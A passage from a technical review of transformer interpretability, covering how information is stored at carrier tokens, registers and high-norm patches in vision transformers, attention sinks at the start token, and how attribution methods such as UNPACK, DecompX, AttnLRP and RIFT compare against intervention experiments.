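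|---|---|---|
| Query at the colon | 14 | 4.25 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 8 | 3.51 |
| Keys of boxes only | 7 | 0.04 |
| Keys of objects only | 9 | 4.35 |
| Query and both sets of keys | 0.9 | 1.57 |
| Random direction | 0.8 | 0.48 |

Changing the query and the keys together barely moved attention, as expected if the heads compare markers. The third row shows why attention maps can mislead. Changing the keys of the boxes moved a lot of attention but barely changed the answer, because the attention went to box names, which don't supply the object.

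In Gemma-3-12B the effects had a similar pattern but were much weaker, and in two Llama models most of the marker information was in the keys. All the prompts used single-letter box labels and one-word objects, and most had only one swap.

"Swap" would get a high deletion score in this prompt, because the answer is "rabbit" without the swap sentence. That sentence contains neither object, but it changes which one the model retrieves.

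### Updating only when the question arrives

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion with longer prompts. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

They trained linear probes on the last position of CodeLlama-13B. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes that predicted which box each object was in stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The last position thus held the contents of the queried box but only a little about the others. Contents from before the latest changes did not become decodable in earlier layers than the final contents, although they would be expected to if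 the model worked through the changes in order. Tang and colleagues conclude that models gather the relevant changes in parallel once the question identifies a box.

The model handles a removal by tagging the removed object, but the tag suppresses that object in every box, not just the one the prompt names. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt continues "Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains". The instruction shouldn't affect Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left out the hat in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag at the word "hat" in the removal sentence brought the hat back in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

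Probes alone would have identified the wrong token. They decoded the tag at both the object and the box number, slightly more accurately at the box number. But erasing the tag there didn't restore the object as an answer, while erasing it at the object did. A map coloured by probe accuracy would highlight "0" in "Box 0", although the suppression comes from "hat". A deletion score for the removal sentence would correctly show that the sentence suppresses the answer "hat", which would help someone find the error, but it wouldn't show that the model doesn't use the box number.

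### Two characters at one full stop

A position can also hold information about two entities, even if the model uses only part of it for a given question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B eight four-sentence character descriptions, each suggesting a trait such as bravery or calmness. They trained probes on the hidden states at the full stops, at layer 45 of 64.

The probes identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. Earlier characters' traits were harder to recover, except for the first character's. The model represents the current and previous characters in different directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots. A probe limited to one set of directions was 29.7% accurate overall, while one with two sets reached 47.0%.

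They then tested whether the model uses the copy of the previous character, with short lists like "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They patched or steered either a whole sentence or its trait word, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the full stop.

| Question | Does the model use the copy of Alice in Bob's sentence? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Yes |
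| Is anyone tall? | No |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |

For the first question, patching keys in Bob's sentence had a larger effect than patching values. The copy of Alice therefore seems to work mainly as an address that the model uses to find the sentence after Alice's and read "Bob" there. For the second question, feed-forward blocks at Bob's trait appear to compare it with the copy of Alice's trait. For the last two questions, patching Alice's own sentence changed the answer, but patching Bob's had almost no effect, although a probe can find "tall" in both sentences.

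Bob's sentence comes before the question, so a probe could give it the same score for "tall" whatever the question is. An attribution score based on patching would change with the question, and it would correctly give the copy of Alice in Bob's sentence no credit for "Is anyone tall?" But for "Who came after Alice?", a high score on Bob's sentence would combine the effect of Bob's name, which the model outputs, with the effect of the copy, which the model uses to find that name.

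Automatic feature labels can also be wrong, because researchers often name a feature after the text around the tokens where it is most active. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that a feature that means "the previous character is tall" could get a label about Bob because it is active in Bob's sentence.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tried to make models store two relations at one position, using the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance when asked who prepares or consumes what, and much larger open models also made regular mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when each relation had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly even when the relations shared a sentence. They may store both relations at "food", or one there and the other at the full stop. Bogdan and Lindsey measured only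 these models' answers, so they couldn't tell which.

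## Background patches and first tokens: heavy attention, different contents

Transformers sometimes attend heavily to tokens that seem unrelated to the answer. A vision transformer that identifies a bird may attend heavily to a patch of empty sky, and a language model may give most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. The two attention maps look alike, but the hidden state at the sky patch can contain information about the whole image, while the one at the start marker is usually the same for every text.

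### Background patches with very long vectors

Researchers often plot how much a vision transformer's CLS position attends to each patch in the last layer to find out which parts of an image the model relies on. In DINO (2021), these plots tend to outline the main object. In its successor, DINOv2, bright spots also appear in the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports similar spots in OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, and in DeiT-III, which learns from labelled ones.

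In DINOv2, the spots coincide with hidden states with a very large norm (vector length). Most patches had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. In the 40-layer version, these high-norm patches began to stand out around layer 15. They appeared only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to look like their neighbours, as patches of plain sky or grass do.

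Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the long vectors contain. A probe could tell where in the image an ordinary patch came from 41.7% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time for a high-norm patch. Probes also reconstructed the pixels of high-norm patches less accurately. The results reversed when the task was to classify the whole image from a single hidden state:

| Images | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
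|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (many kinds of object) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Birds | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Cars | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

One high-norm patch is enough to classify a car correctly 85% of the time. Such patches mostly show background, but their hidden states contain information about the car. Someone looking only at the attention map might instead suspect that the model recognises cars by the road or the sky, as some models do.

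### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise patches that add little, and reuse their positions to store and process information about the whole image. They therefore gave the models extra positions, called registers, to use instead. Each register's input is a vector learned during training, which is the same for every image. The register passes through the layers along with the patches, and the model discards it at the end.

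With registers, the very long patch vectors disappeared from all three models and the attention maps became much cleaner. One register was enough to clean DINOv2's maps, although Darcet and colleagues used four. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. The gain was much larger for LOST, a method that locates objects from a model's internal features without labels. On one set of photographs, its success rate with DINOv2 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP it fell from 38.8% to 37.1%, so removing the long vectors doesn't always make the features more useful for finding objects.

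The probes show that high-norm patches contain global information, and adding registers shows that a model can do without those patches if it has somewhere else to store information. Neither result shows that the model later reads the global information from the patches, as it would have to for them to be carrier positions.

### Moving the bright spots without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, came closer to testing this by controlling where the long vectors appear. In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, the vectors first became long after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and the CLS position then attended heavily to them. Fewer than ten neurons in that block were consistently very active at the affected patches. Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons.

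To move a bright spot, the researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the heavy attention both moved to the chosen patch, and the researchers could arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. Applying the same procedure to random neurons had little effect.

Moving the spots out of the image and into an added token that starts as a vector of zeros gives an existing model a register without retraining. With DINOv2, this raised the success rate of LOST from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. With OpenCLIP, the rate barely changed.

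A different experiment gives the best evidence that high-norm patches lose their local detail. OpenAI's CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it, and such attacks succeeded on 50.5% of test images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm vectors onto the patches with the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as the 7.6% they got by blanking out the writing in the image.

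The evidence that models use the global information is weaker. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activity elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%. But they also note that the large activations can appear either in a token or as an attention bias, a term added to the attention calculation. If a fixed bias is enough, the model may need something to attend to rather than the description of the image that a probe finds in the token.

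Their test on LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which combines an image encoder with a language model, also supports this. In the unmodified system, the language model attended heavily to the encoder's high-norm patches. Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm vectors into an added token in the encoder and withheld that token from the language model. This concentrated attention disappeared, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. So the language model could do without whatever those patches had contained, perhaps because the other patches supplied the same information.

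### Which claims hold for other vision models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiments and extended them to more models, including Swin and PVT, which process an image at several resolutions.

| Claim about the original models | Result of the reassessment |
|---|---|
| Bright spots on attention maps are high-norm patches | True of the largest DINOv2 model. In the next largest, a patch can draw heavy attention without having a long vector |
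| Large models develop high-norm patches | True, but small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have them too |
| They occur where neighbouring patches look alike | Also true of OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, barely true of Swin-S and not true of PVT-b2 |
| They have lost local detail but hold global information | Clear in the largest DINOv2 model, mixed elsewhere |
| Registers clean the maps without reducing accuracy | True of DINOv2, the only family with released versions to test |

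Darcet and colleagues had already noticed high-norm patches in the base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so the second result corrects their work less than it seems to. The first matters more for anyone reading an attention map, because heavy attention and high norm are separate properties. Darcet and colleagues treated them as the same because the two coincide in the one model they analysed closely.

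Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the fourth claim on ImageNet. In the largest DINOv2 model, a classifier was right 50.0% of the time with an ordinary patch and 68.3% with a high-norm one, a much larger gap than the original three points. High-norm patches did about ten points better in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M and two points better in Swin-S, but about six points worse in PVT-b2.

The loss of position information was less consistent. In OpenCLIP-B, a probe identified the exact position of high-norm patches slightly more often than it did for ordinary patches (8.2% against 6.8%), although its guesses were further off on average. In PVT-b2, it was right 100% of the time for high-norm patches, which would happen if they always occurred in the same place. In this comparison, the longest 2% of vectors in every model count as high-norm, even in models like the smallest DINOv2 that have no distinct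 group of long vectors.

Registers don't remove every misleading bright spot in the background. According to *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), they reduce the number of high-norm patches, but high norms are not the root cause of high scores on irrelevant background. The paper attributes these scores to what it calls lazy aggregation. A model trained only on whole-image labels doesn't have to keep global information on the object, so it also spreads it over the background. Removing the half of the patches with the highest scores had a negligible effect on a trained model's ImageNet accuracy, so a high score doesn't mean that the model needs the patch. *ViT-5* (2026) still includes registers in an updated design and attributes its cleaner maps to a combination of registers and relative position encoding.

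### Attention sinks in language models

Many language models add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token to every text. It often draws most of the attention, whatever the text is about. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, cite a finding that the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. They define an attention sink as a token $j$ whose total incoming attention is far above the average:

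$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_{i,j} > \tau\,\mu$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $\mu$ is the average total per token and $\tau$ is a threshold, for which they give 1,000 as an example. Since the weights from each position sum to one, $\mu$ is exactly 1 and no token can receive more than $L$. A text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink at that threshold, so studies of short texts need a lower threshold.

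Su and colleagues add that a sink must also carry little information, and they give BOS and background patches in vision transformers as examples. The background patch example confuses the input with the hidden state. The pixels in a patch of sky carry little information, but in DINOv2 the patch's hidden state may be one of the model's best summaries of the image.

Models depend on their sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues discovered this when they tried to save memory by letting a model attend only to recent tokens. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out of range, when the model's predictions became drastically worse. Keeping four initial tokens available fixed the problem.

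### Why sinks form

The most common explanation is that the softmax forces attention weights to sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head compares its query with 200 irrelevant tokens, which all get a score of 0, and with BOS, which gets a score of 8. The weight on BOS is then

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+200} \approx 0.94$$

If the value vector at BOS is close to zero, the head adds only about 6% of the average of the other values to the residual stream. The large weight on BOS effectively switches the head off, much as attention to the separator seems to do in BERT. These scores are invented, but experiments support the idea. Su and colleagues describe a GPT-2 model trained with an extra key and value in each head that were not tied to any token. Spare attention could go there, and the attention sink disappeared.

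This experiment also fits a slightly different account, in which the sink supplies a fixed bias. Its value vector can be nonzero, as long as it adds nearly the same thing at every position and for every text. In another account, the sink limits mixing. If every head copied information at every layer, the hidden states at different positions would become more and more alike, but a head that attends to the sink leaves them unchanged. Switching off a head and limiting mixing may be the same mechanism, seen in one layer and in the whole model.

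Other research explains more about how sinks form than why. A few extremely large activations give the sink token its unusual vector. One model divides its feed-forward layers into 6,144 separate networks, and removing three of them destroyed the sinks, after which the model began to produce repetitive text. One proposal is that the sink is a fixed reference point for the other hidden states, but Su and colleagues note that most of the evidence for this is correlational.

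Sinks can also occur outside the first position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that sinks in a translation model depend on the type of token and occur at language tags and punctuation. In diffusion language models, they can move from one step to the next and often fall on mask tokens or white space, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). A comma that receives heavy attention could therefore be a sink in one model and store the meaning of a clause in another.

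### What the first token can contain

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes two readings of the sink in earlier research. In one it is a null position for heads with nothing to do, and in the other it is a staging area where the model leaves information to collect later. For a BOS token in an ordinary causal model, the second reading can't be right if the information comes from the prompt. The causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, so its hidden state at each layer depends only on its state at the layer before:

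$$x_0^{\ell} = F_\ell\big(x_0^{\ell-1}\big)$$

If the first token is always BOS, this state is the same for every prompt. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) confirmed this in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* They ran eight prompts through Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and the state at BOS was identical across prompts in every layer they measured. Its vector was about 14 times as long as a typical one, so it resembles DINOv2's background patches in both its length and the attention it receives.

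Ruscio and colleagues also trained probes to identify the topic of 64 Wikipedia passages on four topics, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes at the most attended positions were right 21.9% of the time. In Mistral-7B, probes at the positions where the topic was easiest to decode were right about 40% of the time. They report that such positions receive about a thousandth of the attention that the sinks do, but the values they print differ by a factor of only 150 to 290 and come from different models.

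The probe results are also noisy. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy at sink positions ranges from 31% to 37%, including 34% for BOS in Mistral, where the state is identical for every passage and can't contain information about the topic. If chance can produce 34%, then 40% at the best of many positions and layers is not strong evidence of content. For BOS, the causal mask argument is more convincing than the probe.

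The probe would matter more for models like Qwen2.5, which don't add BOS, so the first token is the first word of the text. But a topic probe can only rule out information about the topic. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen 300 prompts that differed only in their first token. In two heads that attend almost entirely to that token, its identity explained 91% and 86% of the main variation in the output. The sink therefore passed on information about which word came first, although the topic probe had found nothing there.

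Although its state is constant, BOS seems to help the model locate the beginning of the text. The position encoding in these models gives attention heads only the distance between two tokens, but the heads' attention also depends on how far each token is from the start. Some of this dependence remained when Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing the input vector of BOS with that of a random token reduced the remaining dependence by 40% at the first five positions.

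The sink also tends to follow BOS. When Ruscio and colleagues moved it to position 8, the heaviest attention followed in both Llama and Mistral. Replacing BOS with an uncommon word nearly eliminated the sink in Llama, but the figures for Mistral don't show a clear drop.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade et al., 2026) puts information into the empty BOS position by letting BOS attend to the whole prompt at a single layer while the model processes it. Later tokens can then get a summary of the prompt from a position they already attend to. In four vision-language models, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over step-by-step prompting alone. It also weakened the sink and shifted attention towards the prompt tokens, so the gain may come from that shift as much as from the summary. An attention map from the modified model would still show some weight on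 BOS, but the hidden state there would depend on the prompt.

### Attribution to the start token

Sinks affect attribution scores as well as attention maps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe a system that automatically explains what groups of neurons do. It estimates how much of a neuron's activation $m$ comes from each input token:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$$

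Arora and colleagues calculated this for 128 neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. In the later layers, most of the attribution went to BOS. They suspect the attention sink causes this, and they exclude BOS from all their analyses.

This makes sense if the aim is to find which words activate a neuron, because BOS is the same in every passage and can't explain why the neuron responds to one and not another. Activation patching would give BOS a score of zero, because it misses whatever two prompts have in common. This attribution does count what the prompts share, and the experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows that a model can fail without its first tokens. A score of zero and a score of more than half can therefore both be correct.

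However, excluding BOS can hide the influence of other words. The method holds attention weights fixed, so if the word "not" makes a head stop attending to BOS and start copying from an adjective, the method credits only the adjective. The remaining scores also account for less than half of the total in those layers, which a reader of the explanation could easily miss.

### When image tokens stop mattering

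In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into hundreds of tokens, and a language model processes them together with the question. Many methods save time by discarding the image tokens that seem least important, often based on attention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* that in deep layers these methods do no better than discarding tokens at random.

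They measured how much one image token contributes by itself. At layer $i$, they removed all image tokens except token $k$ and recorded the probability of the right answer, $p_k$. They then removed that token too, which gave $p_{\text{text}}$:

$$I_i(k) = p_k - p_{\text{text}}$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses 576 tokens per image, scores in the early layers were high around the main objects. For a picture of a baseball player, the tokens near the player mattered most and those showing grass mattered little. The differences began to shrink at about layer 9, and by layer 16 all the scores were close to zero.

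The score can miss information spread over several tokens, such as a word that runs across several patches. It also uses the right answer, so it isn't surprising that keeping only the high-scoring tokens improved the model's accuracy. Wu and colleagues avoided both problems with a simpler test, in which they removed all the image tokens at a given layer and looked for the layer after which this did little harm. They call this layer the information horizon.

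| Model | General questions about an image | Reading text in an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | About layer 15 | About layer 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About layer 20 | About layer 27 |

By then, the information the model needs from the image must have reached the text positions, just as a fact about a country moves from the country's name to the last position of a prompt. The model needs the image tokens for longer in tasks that depend on fine detail.

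In layers beyond the horizon, a map of attention to the image can still have a brightest patch, especially if the software rescales the colours for each layer. That patch may show the right object, and the model may have used it in earlier layers. But the model would give nearly the same answer if all image tokens were removed in these later layers, so the map can't show which ones it relied on. Between layers 16 and 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of the token selection methods that Wu and colleagues tested did better than random selection.

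### Full and empty registers in one model

Long vectors can hold a lot of information or almost none, even within one model. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that generate images by removing noise step by step. These models have no unusually long patch vectors, probably because the training objective depends on every patch, leaving none free for other uses. When the researchers added registers, some of the registers developed very long vectors, and the images improved.

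The researchers then tried to classify the image from each register separately. A linear classifier was right about 90% of the time with some registers of moderate length, about 40% with others, and only about 2% with the longest ones. Registers that held information also attended to recognisable parts of the picture, such as a bird's beak, a branch or the jungle background, while the longest ones showed no such pattern.

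This is the opposite of DINOv2, where the patches with the longest vectors summarize the image better than the other patches do. A bright spot can therefore mark either a store of global information or an almost empty token, and neither the amount of attention nor the length of the vector is enough to tell which.

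## Attribution scores tested against interventions

A token with a high attribution score may be the source of some information, a position that relays it, or neither. To find out which methods still identify the source, researchers need cases where interventions have already shown what the model's answer depends on. One of the best-studied cases is a sentence with a repeated name.

### The repeated name in GPT-2

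GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, it preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which work in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and others to the word after it. Their output signals that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before.
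2. At the last position, four heads attend mainly to the second "John" (average weight 0.51) and copy this signal.
3. The signal changes the queries of the heads that copy names into the answer, so that they attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

The second "John" is therefore a carrier position, but it carries mostly the location of the first "John". When the researchers replaced the outputs of the heads in step 1 with outputs from sentences in which that location was different, this did at least 88% as much damage as tampering with the heads in step 2. Replacing them with outputs from sentences with a different name in the same places did less than 8% as much.

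Because of this mechanism, an extra mention of "Mary" makes GPT-2 less likely to answer "Mary". If the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes before John gives the drink, both names are repeats, and GPT-2 wrongly prefers "John" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Any method that assumes a word always supports itself as the answer will get the effect of the extra mention wrong.

### Different credit for the same word

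Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested whether a token attribution can reflect what the second "John" does. Their method, UNPACK, starts from the model's score for one output word at the last position and works backwards, dividing the score among the heads, feed-forward blocks and input vector that contributed to it. It then divides each head's share among the positions the head attended to, according to how much each supplied. Each position's share is split into equal thirds, which go to the earlier components that built the head's query, key and value. The process repeats until the whole score has been assigned to the input tokens.

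The query third matters here because the second "John" works by changing a query. The method assumes the equal split rather than measuring it, but the routes it finds agree with path patching. The heads from step 2 had a median rank of 1 among the heads that feed the queries of the name-copying heads, compared with 10 among those that feed the keys.

Chen and colleagues then calculated how much credit each mention of "John" gets for the answer "John" rather than "Mary". The first mention got 22.2% of the total positive credit and the second got 7.3%.

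GPT-2 rejects "John" mainly because the name is repeated, but the second score is still positive. A reader who saw only the 7.3% would think that the second mention makes "John" slightly more likely. The score is positive because it combines two effects: the model can copy a name from the prompt, and repeating a name triggers suppression.

To separate the two effects, the researchers used control sentences with three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". "Tom" gets 23.9% of the credit for the answer "Tom", which shows how much copying is worth when nothing suppresses it. It gets 8.7% for the unrelated answer "John", which shows what any name in that place would get. The amount of suppression is then

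$$E = \frac{23.9 - 7.3}{23.9 - 8.7} = 1.09$$

where 0 means no suppression and 1 means that suppression has cancelled all the credit for copying. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the first "John" always got more credit than the second, and in three of them the second "John" got negative credit.

Controls also mattered for components. First-layer components were credited with large contributions whether or not a name was repeated, while the heads from the known circuit lost much of their credited contribution when the repetition was removed. Chen and colleagues conclude that a large contribution doesn't imply a causal effect, and that distinguishing the two requires a matched control sentence. Some tasks have no obvious control of this kind.

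### What propagation methods assume about relays

UNPACK is one of many methods that follow contributions through the layers. The methods differ in what they track when a position passes on information it received earlier.

Norm-weighted attention uses the lengths of the contributed vectors instead of the attention weights. It describes only one layer, so researchers usually multiply the results across layers, as GlobEnc does.

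Lengths can also mislead when vectors cancel. Suppose three positions contribute the vectors (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). By length, the third position gets only 10% of the credit. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead measure how close each contribution $T_{ij}$ is to the total $y_i$:

$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\big)$$

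This measure assigns all the credit to the third position because the other two vectors are too far from the total. The method, ALTI, then multiplies the scores across layers.

An attention head can copy only some of the information stored at an intermediate token, but multiplication assumes that it copies all of it in proportion. If 45% of the comma's state comes from "awful", then 45% of anything a later head takes from the comma is attributed to "awful", even if the head copied none of the information that came from that word.

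Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this assumption by keeping a separate vector for each input token at every position, so that

$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

where $x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$ is the part of the hidden state at position $i$ that comes from token $k$. Each part goes through the same value matrices as the whole state. If a head ignores the part of the comma's state that came from "awful", that part shrinks to nothing and "awful" gets no credit. For feed-forward blocks, which are not linear, the method treats each neuron as a straight line through zero and its actual value. This keeps the sum exact, but the division among tokens is an approximation, especially when a neuron responds only to a combination of words.

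DecompX holds attention weights fixed, so it gives tokens no credit for influencing where heads attend. In the repeated-name sentence, it could trace "Mary" through the head that copies it to the output, but it would not show why that head attends to "Mary".

Relevance propagation also works backwards from an output score, using rules that keep the total credit constant from layer to layer. One version, AttnLRP, passes credit through the softmax to the queries and keys, while another, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. Information Flow Routes also traces contributions backwards, using a closeness measure like ALTI's. Its scores are never negative and don't depend on which output word the reader asks about. Chen and colleagues compared all three with UNPACK on GPT-2 small. The table gives percentages of the total positive credit.

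| Method | First "John" for "John" | Second "John" for "John" | "Tom" for "Tom" | "Tom" for "John" | Suppression $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 22.2 | 7.3 | 23.9 | 8.7 | 1.09 |
| AttnLRP | 43.7 | 2.1 | 54.5 | −4.3 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.9 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Information Flow Routes | 11.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | undefined |

The two methods that give credit to queries and keys find the most suppression. CP-LRP still finds some, probably because the attention weights it holds fixed are already low for "John", so there is less copying to credit. Its scores reflect the effect of the suppression but can't attribute that effect to the second "John". Chen and colleagues point out that no one knows the correct values, so a higher $E$ doesn't mean a method is better.

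### The path of least resistance

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) compares attention rollout and attention flow with a new score that also uses only attention weights but follows a single route. RIFT treats the model as an electrical network in which every position at every layer is a junction. The conductance $c_\ell(i,j)$ between position $j$ and position $i$ in the next layer is the weight that standard rollout gives this link. The resistance of a link is $1/c$, and the resistance of a route is the sum of its links' resistances. A token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of the lowest-resistance route from that token to the answer position.

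There are far too many routes to check one by one, so the algorithm starts at the last layer and works down. Let $B_\ell(j)$ be the least resistance from position $j$ after layer $\ell$ to the answer position $t$. At the top, $B_L(t)=0$ and every other position has infinite resistance. Each lower layer then follows from the one above:

$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i\ge j}\left[\frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i)\right]$$

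One pass gives the score of every token, in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt.

The earlier two-layer example, in which a comma gathers information from "awful", shows how RIFT handles a relay. The direct route from "awful" to the final position has a resistance of 1 + 1/0.05 = 21. The route through the comma has a resistance of only 1/0.45 + 1/0.40 = 4.7, so RIFT uses that route and gives "awful" a score of 0.21 and the comma 0.23. RIFT therefore identifies the source, but its scores don't show whether the comma's own content matters as well. Like rollout, it also leaves out the value vectors.

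To test the scores, Jin and colleagues gave four models with up to 4 billion parameters prompts that contained short records such as "river: M", mixed with irrelevant prose. Each model had to give the letter for one key. In harder versions, it had to follow a chain of two records or choose the first of two conflicting values.

For each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens one at a time with others of the same kind, such as one unused letter for another. They measured how much each replacement changed the gap between the score for the right letter and the score for a letter that never appeared as a value. They tried two random replacements for each token and used the average size of the change as the label.

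They also measured how well each score separates the tokens of the relevant records from the other scored tokens. The AUROC is the chance that a random relevant token scores higher than a random irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives AUROCs for all four models on held-out prompts. The correlations are for two versions of Qwen3-1.7B on an earlier set of prompts.

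| Score | AUROC | Correlation with replacement effect | Correlation with nearness to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.95–0.99 | 0.59 and 0.62 | 0.19 and 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.58–0.73 | 0.02 and 0.28 | −0.73 and −0.60 |
| Attention flow | 0.43–0.61 | −0.13 and 0.00 | −1.00 and −1.00 |
| Nearness to the answer | 0.39–0.57 | 0.13 and 0.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

RIFT is clearly better at finding the right record than attention flow, which does little better than guessing. But AUROC is a fairly easy test for RIFT because it only requires locating the record. Marking the tokens of the relevant records gives a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 with the replacement effects, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63 on the same held-out prompts. Among the remaining tokens, where effects were small and noisy, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33.

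RIFT did slightly better on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.67 in two models. It ranked the answer word first among the 12 scored words in 55 of 64 prompts in one model and 60 of 64 in the other. Rollout, flow and nearness did so in at most 13 prompts.

These tests provide little evidence about relays, because in 94% to 100% of held-out prompts the best route from the token that contained the answer went directly to the answer position. A method that used only the strongest direct attention weight did nearly as well as RIFT in some of the tests. The model may have relayed other information, but the tests didn't include a case like the mood stories in Pythia, where interventions had already identified a comma as a carrier.

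### Why rollout and flow favour early tokens

On the held-out prompts, attention flow ranked the scored tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 cases, so in these models it effectively measured position. Rollout wasn't much better. Its scores correlated with nearness to the answer at −0.91 to −0.54 across all the held-out sets. The replacement effects had almost no relation to position, because the relevant record could be anywhere in the prompt.

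The causal mask explains most of this. A route through the network takes one step per layer, and each step either stays at the same position or moves to a later one. The number of routes from position $s$ to the answer position $t$ in $L$ layers is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

A 28-layer model has 28 routes to the answer position from the token just before it, but about $3\times10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. If all links were equally strong, rollout would be proportional to the number of routes, and attention flow would be proportional to $t-s+1$. RIFT would give every token the same score because it uses only the best route.

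*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models made only of attention layers with a causal mask, the product of the attention matrices converges on the first token as the number of layers increases. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each position gives equal weight to itself and every earlier position. After one layer, the last position draws a third from each token. After two layers, the shares are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and after three they are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The first token's share grows with each layer because the other positions also draw on it. Real attention weights aren't equal, but the tendency is general.

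This proof leaves out the residual stream. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, included it and found that the collapse depends on attention's share $\lambda_\ell$ in each layer $\ell$. The collapse onto the first token occurs in the limit only if the sum of $\lambda_\ell$ over all layers grows without bound. Standard rollout sets $\lambda_\ell$ to 0.5 in every layer, so the sum always grows without bound. In most of the models they measured, the actual share decreased with depth.

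With these measured shares, they calculated how much influence each position should have, without using any text. The calculated influence was high at the beginning and end and low in the middle. It closely matched a gradient-based measure of influence averaged over 1,000 texts, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for BLOOM-176B and 0.88 for MPT-7B. Without the residual stream, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.43.

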